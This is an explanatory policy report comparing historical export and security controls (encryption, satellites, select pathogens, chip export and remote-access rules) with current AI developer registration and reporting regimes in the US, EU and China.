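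Industry influenced the outcome more than the courts did. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign customers could buy it elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. More than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. Officials gave way because the control was costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreigners, even though the FBI still warned that criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption.

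In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export consumer encryption products with keys of any length after one technical review. It kept the ban on exports to seven countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism. Some reporting and licensing rules remain.

The liberalisation of encryption exports survived the next emergency, the attacks of September 2001. Two days after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law giving the authorities access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within about a month. Strong encryption was by then part of ordinary web browsers, so restoring the old export control, which treated encryption as a munition, would have disrupted millions of people and companies.

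### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule completed a four-year effort by the Biden administration to limit China's access to advanced chips. The rule divided the world into three tiers, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Close allies could buy without limit, most other countries could buy limited numbers, and countries of concern could buy none. The caps on the middle tier were meant to limit how many chips could reach China through smugglers or rented data centres.

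Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* reports that Oracle, a large cloud company, attacked it as extreme overreach. Countries in the middle tier also objected. The rule gave companies four months to prepare, and a new president took office a week after it was published. Before the main requirements took effect, opponents could therefore lobby an administration that had no stake in the rule.

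The administration found it easier to stop enforcing the rule than to agree on a replacement. In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft under which foreign countries wanting 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The department withdrew it on 13 March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration.

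Officials had also been loosening the older controls on China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia has since said it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

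### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also addressed a gap in the chip controls, which had let Chinese companies rent time in Malaysia on advanced Nvidia chips that they could not buy. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists BIS's reasons, which include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

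The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 16,000, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The Diffusion Rule had let a buyer import about 1,700 such chips without a licence, so the new limit is less than half the old exemption. Because the limit is set in computing power, it will cover fewer chips as they get faster.

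An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. If a Chinese company uses 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, and the two data centres share work as a single system, the total is 800 and the supplier needs a licence. According to National Law Review (2026), an operator also needs permission if it starts using installed chips to provide this much computing to a Chinese company, even if the original export was legal. The requirement does not apply to computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

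Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify the existing prohibition that these licences would lift. For now the deadline is mainly a threat to cut off supplies, which should be effective against any operator that plans to buy more American chips.

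BIS had not previously treated remote use as an export, so its legal authority for the rule is uncertain for much the same reason as it was for the June 2026 model controls. The House bill on remote access, which BIS had supported, has not become law, but BIS issued the rule anyway. Before the rule came out, a lawyer told The Information that it was "widely acknowledged" that the department could not enforce a regulation on remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. It may help the department in court that the rule links the requirement to shipments and changes in the use of chips, instead of to the rental service alone.

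### What the Nvidia affair changed

On 29 October 2026 [newspaper] reported that American intelligence officials believed [executive], formerly of [data centre company], to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with the chief executive of [chip company]. He acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. The Commerce Department released the chip rule four days later. The company's board reinstated him on 23 November after [president] pressed it to do so.

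News organisations have not confirmed the spying allegation, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Officials had been working on the remote-access rule for months, although CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* presented it as following the scandal and the dates suggest a hurried response. The Information reported before September that Commerce might soon show a remote-access rule to trade groups. One reason for the rule was Kimi K3, a model that a White House official alleged in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* shows that BIS was already warning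 suppliers in May 2025 about data centres that train models for Chinese companies. The government's investigation of Megaspeed had begun in 2024, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The scandal may still explain why the rule came out in November, by opening a policy window. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule but was in a poor position to resist it after its chief executive resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

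The scandal also seems to have weakened the Commerce Department's position in government. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called it unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule this way, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and several others had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November. That decision is easier to attribute to the scandal than the rule is, because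 Commerce acted on old suspicions only after they were publicised.

It is less clear whether the scandal changed the rule's contents. According to earlier reports, the rule would cover Norway and South Africa, and would exempt American-run data centres that block users in embargoed countries. The final version is looser in one respect, because neither country is among the five it lists. It is stricter in another, because it exempts many American buyers from the licences for those five countries but not from the limit on remote access. No public draft shows when officials made these changes.

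### The chip bills in Congress

The clearest effect of the scandal may be on legislation. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, from the annual defence bill. A year later, party leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed to put three stricter measures into the defence bill; Senator Tim Scott was the last to agree, on 3 December 2026, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

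The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law in early December, when neither house had passed the final defence bill and its text was not public. Their passage is likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

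According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, a House committee had approved all three bills earlier in the year, so the scandal did not produce them either. But it made them harder to oppose. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bills, said siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House.

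Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ on how long its ban would last. Eastland says it would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The difference matters less than it seems, because "at least 18 months" sets a minimum and not an expiry date. Either version would also put into statute a restriction that the Commerce Department can now loosen by itself, as it did for the H200. The satellite case shows that statutory restrictions can take a long time to undo.

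### Why some controls loosened and others held

| Control | Trigger | Legal form | Duration | Main causes of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic information | Spy case during the passage of a bill | Statute | 80 years so far | Needs of power companies and allies |
| Commercial satellites | Failed launches in China and a political scandal | Statute | About 15 years for most countries, still in force for China | Lost sales and a favourable security review |
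| Encryption | Cold War | Regulation | Decades, mostly lifted in 2000 | Foreign products, industry pressure and lawsuits |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rivalry with China | Interim final rule | 22 months, without enforcement of its main requirements | Change of president, industry and foreign protests |
| Remote access to chips | Chinese use of foreign data centres | Interim final rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | None so far |

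Foreign supply partly explains why some controls lasted longer than others. By 1999 anyone could buy strong encryption outside the United States, so the American control mostly hurt American sellers. The few governments that know how to build nuclear weapons don't much want to publish the details, so American secrecy remains more useful there. Advanced chips are more like nuclear weapons than encryption for now, because few companies can make them and those companies depend on equipment from the United States and its allies. If Chinese companies learn to make comparable chips in large numbers, Nvidia will have a much better argument for being allowed to export its own.

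But foreign supply can't explain when controls were loosened. European companies were already selling good satellites when Congress imposed the munitions rules, yet the rules lasted about 15 years. A president could loosen the encryption controls with an order and new regulations, whereas loosening the satellite rules took an act of Congress. Controls set by statute are slow to change but not permanent. Congress amended the atomic secrecy statute twice in its first 12 years, when companies and allies needed access.

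Companies that lose money because of a control also need political support to get it lifted. Encryption companies had banks, online shops and civil liberties groups on their side, and their products protected ordinary customers. Nvidia won in 2025 through its own strength and the president's support, but a year later it was losing on a similar question. Its chips had not changed much, but members of Congress no longer wanted to be seen helping it.

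The controls that lasted longest did not restrict friendly buyers. Atomic secrecy became easier to maintain after Congress made exceptions for power companies and Britain. Satellite export rules ended for allies but not for China, and the ban on exporting encryption to a few hostile countries outlasted the general control. The Diffusion Rule's caps on most of the world are gone, but the earlier restrictions on China remain. Posner and Vermeule could argue that these controls ought to last because the danger comes from hostile countries. The pattern fits the blame mechanism equally well, because customers in hostile countries have few defenders in Washington.

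We could tell the two explanations apart if a control remained after the danger from the rival it targeted had fallen, but none of these cases clearly shows that. The new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are an easier test of the pattern itself. They burden many buyers who have nothing to do with China, so if the pattern holds, the government will relax them well before it allows Chinese companies to rent more chips.

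## What do registration and screening regimes look like from the inside?

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people in the United States had permission to work with the germs and poisons that the government considers most dangerous, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. They worked at 230 registered organisations, mostly universities and state or local laboratories, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Officials refused permission to 18 people that year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the programme, which registers each laboratory and screens each person who works with these germs and poisons.

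The European Union, China and California already require AI developers to report to the authorities. These duties apply to companies and their models, and none requires individual researchers to register.

### How three scares built the programme

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. The supplier told him that only an established laboratory could open an account, so he faxed it false information on forged letterhead and gave his home address. When he phoned to complain about the delay, he described the experiments he was planning, and the staff became suspicious and told the CDC. The police found the vials, still sealed, in the glove compartment of his car.

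*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) points out that no law prevented Harris from buying plague. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud because the only crime prosecutors could prove was his lie on the form. Morse, a CDC scientist, helped lead the committee that designed the government's response. Congress wrote the committee's plan into law in April 1996, and a year later anyone sending or receiving one of 42 listed agents had to register with the CDC. A laboratory that already had anthrax and did not send it elsewhere did not have to tell anyone.

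That gap became important in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax, but the CDC could name only those that had sent or received it since 1997. In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act barred several categories of people from possessing listed agents. An act of June 2002 required laboratories to register any listed agents they held, and required a check on each person with access. It also gave the government power to inspect the laboratories and created a second list for diseases of animals and plants.

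The new rules were designed mainly to keep dangerous outsiders away from the agents. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime scientist at the Army's own infectious disease institute, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In July 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the agents most open to deliberate misuse. Officials selected 13, which they call Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must now assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and continue assessing them afterwards.

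This history supports Posner and Vermeule's point that emergencies provide information. Each scare exposed a real gap, and each new rule addressed it. But officials added each new rule to the existing ones, and no one relaxed the rules on outsiders even after it emerged that the attacker was probably an insider.

The programme has shrunk in other ways. The law requires officials to review the list at least every two years, and in January 2025 they removed three species of *Brucella*, until then the agents most often registered with the CDC. The number of people with access has fallen by about a third since the end of 2012, when it was 13,171. More than 400 facilities had registered by then, compared with 230 organisations now. Those that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. That may be the whole explanation, but some may have stopped working with the agents because the paperwork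 was too expensive.

### From the list to the laboratory

Whether an agent is on the human disease list depends on how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. Economic damage and trade matter more for the agricultural list. Staff at a veterinary laboratory may therefore need FBI screening to work with a virus that is harmless to people.

An organisation that wants to use a listed agent submits a form describing its buildings, the agents, the planned work, the rooms where the work will happen, and everyone who will have access. Officials review the form and then inspect the site. The organisation may not acquire the agent until it has a certificate.

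Getting a certificate can take years. Officials dealt with 15 new applications in 2024, 12 of which had arrived in earlier years. They approved seven, including one from 2019. A laboratory that already has a certificate must get approval before making most changes. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four for each registered organisation, and more than half changed the description of a research project. A scientist whose results suggest a different experiment may have to wait for approval before trying it.

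The most hazardous experiments need separate permission. These include making a listed germ resistant to a drug when the germ is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The programme received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them.

### Who may not enter

Each person with access must pass a security risk assessment, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes as an electronic records check. The FBI looks for facts that disqualify a person under the law, and no one assesses the applicant's character at this stage. The FBI then sends the result to the programme, which decides on access.

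The 2001 act bars people who:

- are under indictment for, or have a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- are fugitives from justice
- use illegal drugs
- are in the country unlawfully
- have been committed to a mental institution, or found mentally incompetent by a court or similar authority
- have a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- are citizens of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they have a green card.

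The 2002 act added anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organisation, or being an agent of a foreign power.

The bar on nationalities applies only to countries on the State Department's list. An Iranian doctoral student cannot work with anthrax in an American laboratory, however good her record, but a Chinese student can, because China is not on the list. As with the deemed-export rule, a green card ends the restriction.

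Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health bar. None fell under the nationality bar, and none was a suspected terrorist or foreign agent. A laboratory has no reason to put forward someone the FBI must reject, so the nationality bar probably has most of its effect before anyone applies, and refusal figures can't measure that.

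The 18 refusals compare with 4,210 approvals in the same year, a refusal rate of about 0.4%. By 2009 the government had refused 192 of 31,349 applications, a similar rate of 0.6%, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a report by scientists and security experts advising the government. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. At that time people could win an appeal only by showing a factual error, so at least 11% of the 192 refusals were based on one. None of the four people who appealed in 2024 succeeded.

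The National Research Council noted that the check also made no allowance for how long ago an offence had happened or what the circumstances were, whereas officials deciding on a security clearance consider both. A biologist with an old conviction might qualify to read classified intelligence but not to work with a toxin. The council recommended considering the circumstances on appeal, without making every applicant go through a longer investigation.

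### Inspections and renewals

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. It suspended or revoked no registrations, and referred one organisation for possible fines. It also told the FBI about 14 security matters. Nine were reports of missing agents, eight of them caused by poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. The other five included a suspicious email and a trespasser who never reached the registered rooms.

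Laboratories must answer an inspector's findings with proof that they have corrected the problem. In 2025, officials issued 88% of their 164 final inspection reports within the target of 30 business days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

The programme is weaker on independence. In 2017 the GAO criticised its lack of independent oversight and found safety flaws at approved laboratories, The Scientist reported. The CDC and the Agriculture Department both have their own laboratories that use listed agents, so each has an interest in the rules it enforces.

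A laboratory typically has to renew its registration every three years, and a person's clearance also lasts three years. These permissions expire but the programme has no end date, so any delay or missed deadline disadvantages the scientist.

### Has the programme prevented anything?

Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024 or between 2004 and 2010. In the earlier period, they filed 88 reports of losses and 639 of releases. A release is an accident, such as a spill or a needle injury, that exposes a worker or lets an agent escape containment. Officials confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus that disappeared in the post, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it.

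This is a good record, but it is weak evidence that screening works, because thefts were probably rare before the programme too. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked with anthrax in his job and did not need to steal it. A psychiatric panel that later studied his medical records concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it when he was hired. Even today's records check might have missed him, because treatment that a person seeks voluntarily does not count under the mental health bar.

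A determined attacker can also avoid registered laboratories, because many listed agents occur naturally in the United States and someone with some training can isolate them from soil or animals. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman accept that the rules are useful for smallpox, which no longer exists in the wild. For other germs, they argue, such lists may leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics by hindering protective research. Synthetic DNA has opened another gap. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) notes that the controls on viral genetic material cover only whole genomes, so a buyer can order shorter pieces without registering.

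Most accidents happen in laboratories outside the programme. The programme registers laboratories that intend to use an agent, so it can't do much for those that come across one unexpectedly, such as a hospital laboratory that finds a dangerous germ in a patient's sample. In 2024, unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of the 273 releases and 876 of the 945 people who needed medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, though nobody fell ill.

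Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no comparable security law. It relied on ordinary health and safety rules, some dating from 1900, which already required people working with dangerous germs to be qualified and licensed. According to Morse, the Germans treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease. Their approach may have been adequate for Germany, which had not suffered an attack, so the contrast does not show that the American rules were unnecessary.

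### Papers per million dollars

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure how much the programme hindered research. It counted papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws, and compared the counts with American research funding. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes many hospital infections but is not on the list.

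| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The number of papers per million dollars fell even for *Klebsiella*, the unlisted bacterium, so the laws can't explain the whole fall. A million dollars paid for 5.7 times as many anthrax papers before 2002 as afterwards, and 1.5 times as many *Klebsiella* papers. Dividing the anthrax ratio by the *Klebsiella* ratio leaves about a 3.7-fold fall for anthrax that the general trend doesn't explain. The same calculation for Ebola leaves about a 1.5-fold fall.

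Even these adjusted figures overstate the effect of the rules. The government spent far more on anthrax after the letters, and new money rarely produces papers at the old rate. Some of it probably paid for buildings and equipment. Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money bought, and tests on monkeys in high-containment laboratories are expensive with or without a register. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. *Klebsiella* researchers received no comparable increase in funding, so the control can't correct for this. Morse's employer ran the programme, which gave him a reason to defend it, but the objections are sound.

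Other results were better than critics had expected. The total number of papers on both germs rose after 2002, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, although turnover was higher than among *Klebsiella* researchers. American collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax studies that did not use live, dangerous bacteria, which is odd because the rules restricted those studies least. Foreign partners may have avoided the whole subject, or something other than the rules may have been responsible.

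Delays are easier to trace to the rules. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that she waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory when she arrived in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the next level down and begin training. Her laboratory had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection. The Army adds its own rules, including psychological and medical tests, so university scientists may have waited less.

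Researchers generally did not want the programme abolished. In one survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part. In an earlier survey, about 40% had used research money to pay for security upgrades. Approval may have been high partly because several prominent scientists had given up the work when the rules arrived, and so were not among those surveyed. The approval still helps explain why the programme has lasted. Those who disliked it most could move to other research, and those who stayed or joined later regarded it as a normal part of the job.

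### Five threats among 5,000 employees

Most proposals after the Ivins case aimed to identify dangerous insiders before they acted. This is difficult even with a good test, because so few insiders are dangerous.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and five of them would steal its model weights if they could. The company buys a screening test that detects 80% of real threats and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The results would be:

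- real threats found: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- innocent people flagged: 4,995 × 0.02 ≈ 100.

The test flags 104 people, of whom only 4, or 3.8%, are thieves. The fifth thief passes and now has a clean screening result. If the company removed everyone flagged, it would lose 25 innocent employees for each thief it removed.

Reviewing each case can greatly reduce the number of innocent people who lose access. Suppose investigators interview the 104 people, check their finances and contacts, and recognise 90% of the real threats while clearing 95% of the innocent. On average, 3.6 threats and 5 innocent people would lose access, so about 42% of those who lose it would be real threats. If each case takes an investigator two weeks, the review would take one investigator four years, or four investigators one year.

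The review also clears some real thieves, which lowers the share the company catches from 80% to 72%. It can't find a thief who passed the first test, because nobody investigates him. It helps only if the investigators have new evidence. If they look at the same records as before, they will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Real tests can be much worse than this invented one. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the number of errors depends on the test's accuracy, how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure, and how common real threats are. It gives the example of a lie detector used on 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the machine to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, about 16% of all loyal employees. If they reduced the false alarms to about 40, eight of the ten spies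 would pass.

Screening for suspicious backgrounds runs into the same problem, because a trait can be common among spies and still be almost no help in judging whether a particular person is one. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Americans caught spying, which found that 58% of those who started after 1990 had relatives or close friends abroad. If 40% of the company's innocent staff also have such ties, screening for foreign ties would pick out about 2,000 innocent people along with three of the five thieves.

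Tests of mental health or honesty have not solved this either. Some psychological tests predict petty theft and absenteeism fairly well, but no research links their results to betrayal on matters of national security. Studies of terrorists have mostly found them to be psychologically normal. Tests can also make employers careless. A shop owner who screens applicants for honesty may decide the shop no longer needs cameras, and then lose more stock than before.

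The pathogen programme repeats its records check every three years. If this test were repeated as often and its false alarms were random, about 480 innocent employees, nearly one in ten, would fail at least once in five rounds. If the false alarms came from some fixed feature, such as a foreign spouse, the same hundred people would fail every time. The second case harms fewer people but singles out a group, and it is probably closer to how background checks work.

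The FBI check on laboratory staff largely avoids mass false alarms because it looks up facts rather than predicting behaviour. Very few applicants fail it, but nobody knows how many dangerous people pass. The National Research Council concluded that the low refusal rate can't show that the check is flawed unless we know how many applicants are dangerous. For the same reason, the rate can't show that the check works.

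Closer monitoring, which the Tier 1 rules require, can make up for some of what screening misses. A colleague may notice threats, sudden wealth or odd working hours years after someone passes a records check. The US government could have copied the system it uses for nuclear weapons staff, which may include lie detectors, psychological evaluations and credit checks. NSABB (2009), the government's advisory board on biosecurity, thought it unsuitable for pathogens. A nuclear laboratory can check for missing plutonium by weighing its stock, but a few missing bacteria can grow into a new stock overnight.

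### What the European Union requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their top speed would pass that number in about 29 days.

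The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and it keeps a public list of the models covered. The company then has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

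These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself or through outside experts, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

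The Commission can remove a model from the group. Six months after a designation, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider it, and can ask again later if new reasons arise. The Commission can also raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, without a new act of parliament. The rules have no expiry date.

### China's two registers

China requires a filing for AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration, the government's internet regulator, runs the system under measures that took effect in August 2023. A company assesses its own service and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which also tests the model. The company normally cannot launch the service until the filing is complete, so the filing works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for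 302 services.

Much of the test concerns political content. Under the Chinese technical standard, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. Models that are not offered to the public in China do not need a filing, however dangerous they might be.

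The 2023 measures are called "interim", but they have no end date and are now in their fourth year. Fines under the related rules on algorithms are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), much less than a company would lose if it were ordered to shut down a service.

The newer register concerns exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply to running a restricted model abroad but not to letting foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

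This register will end when the final list is issued, but the ministry has set no date for that. Companies will then need a licence for any technology still on the list, which is a stricter requirement than the current one to register it.

### California, New York and a federal duty that ended

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

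California's SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. Officials would surely want to hear about the theft of a model's weights, but the California law counts it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury or meets another part of the definition. By contrast, a laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report the loss immediately, even if it finds the vial an hour later.

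New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The largest will also have to give a new office in the state's financial regulator a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and keep it up to date. This requirement is closer to registration than anything in California's law. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

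The US federal government's review of new models is officially only voluntary, but reporting was once compulsory. In October 2023 President Biden used a law written for wartime production to make developers of the largest models, defined by the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, report their training plans, security measures and test results. The requirement ended less than 15 months later, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order without needing Congress or a court to act.

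### How the registers compare

| Regime | Who registers or reports | Trigger | Who checks | Maximum penalty | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Select Agent Program | Laboratories and each person with access | Use or possession of a listed agent | Federal inspectors and the FBI | Prison, fines, loss of registration | None; permissions normally last three years |
| EU AI Act | Developers | Training above 10^25 calculations, or designation | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
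| China's filing of AI services | Companies offering public services | Power to influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Shutdown of the service | None |
| China's export registration | Exporters | Export of a listed technology | Commerce ministry | Penalties under general trade law | When the final list takes effect |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Training above 10^26 calculations | Emergency services office and attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
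| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers | Training above 10^26 calculations | Financial regulator and attorney general | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

Only the pathogen programme screens individuals. An AI company in California may have to report how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but SB 53 does not require a background check on the engineer who tests the model for that risk. If the test uses a listed pathogen, the FBI must check everyone who handles it. American proposals to vet foreign AI staff would extend individual screening to some AI workers.

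The registers also give officials very different amounts of work. Pathogen inspectors visit laboratories, approve hundreds of amendments a year and check thousands of people, while California's officials mostly receive documents. NSEERS also needed a lot of staff time, and officials cut it back, but the pathogen programme has remained strict for more than 20 years. It has kept the support of most of the scientists it regulates, and officials have been able to drop individual pathogens from the list without ending the programme.

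A list of germs is also easier to trim than a threshold. When officials removed *Brucella*, they could draw on what doctors and vets knew about one disease, but the number of calculations used in training is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Smaller models improve every year, so some dangerous ones will fall below the threshold. The European Commission can change the European threshold on its own. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year and can recommend a new figure, but only the legislature can adopt it.

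## Which precedents fit AI, and where do they break down?

No single precedent fits AI, because an AI system combines things that governments used to control separately. The chips are physical goods, like satellites. The weights are a file that people can copy, like encryption software, and much of the skill of training a model is in researchers' heads. Restrictions on chips, weights and skills will probably last for different lengths of time.

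### Chips, files and knowledge

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because officials can count them and few factories can make the best ones. Some still get through, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. The closest precedent is the ban on sending satellites to China, which outlasted the restrictions on exports to friendly countries. Chip controls on China will probably last too, unless Chinese factories catch up.

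Weights are much harder to contain. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program, but the companies with the best weights want to keep them secret, so they lose little from a ban on exporting them and have little reason to fight it.

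Knowledge can stay secret if very few people have it. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding some results from publication, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it, according to a history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Knowledge of AI is much more widely held. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* A government can't make those papers secret, so it can restrict only newer work and the people who do it.

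### Taking access back

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Sellers of satellites and encryption programs could not, because their customers kept what they had bought. Being able to withdraw access should shorten restrictions, because an official who regrets allowing access can reverse the decision the next day, but it also makes restrictions easy to repeat.

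Nobody can recall published weights, as *The open weight paradox* points out, so officials have more reason to delay their release. Yet American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, according to Harvard Law Review, and the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights exempted most models. In June 2026 the government therefore restricted two models that Anthropic could withdraw, while anyone could still download Chinese models with published weights.

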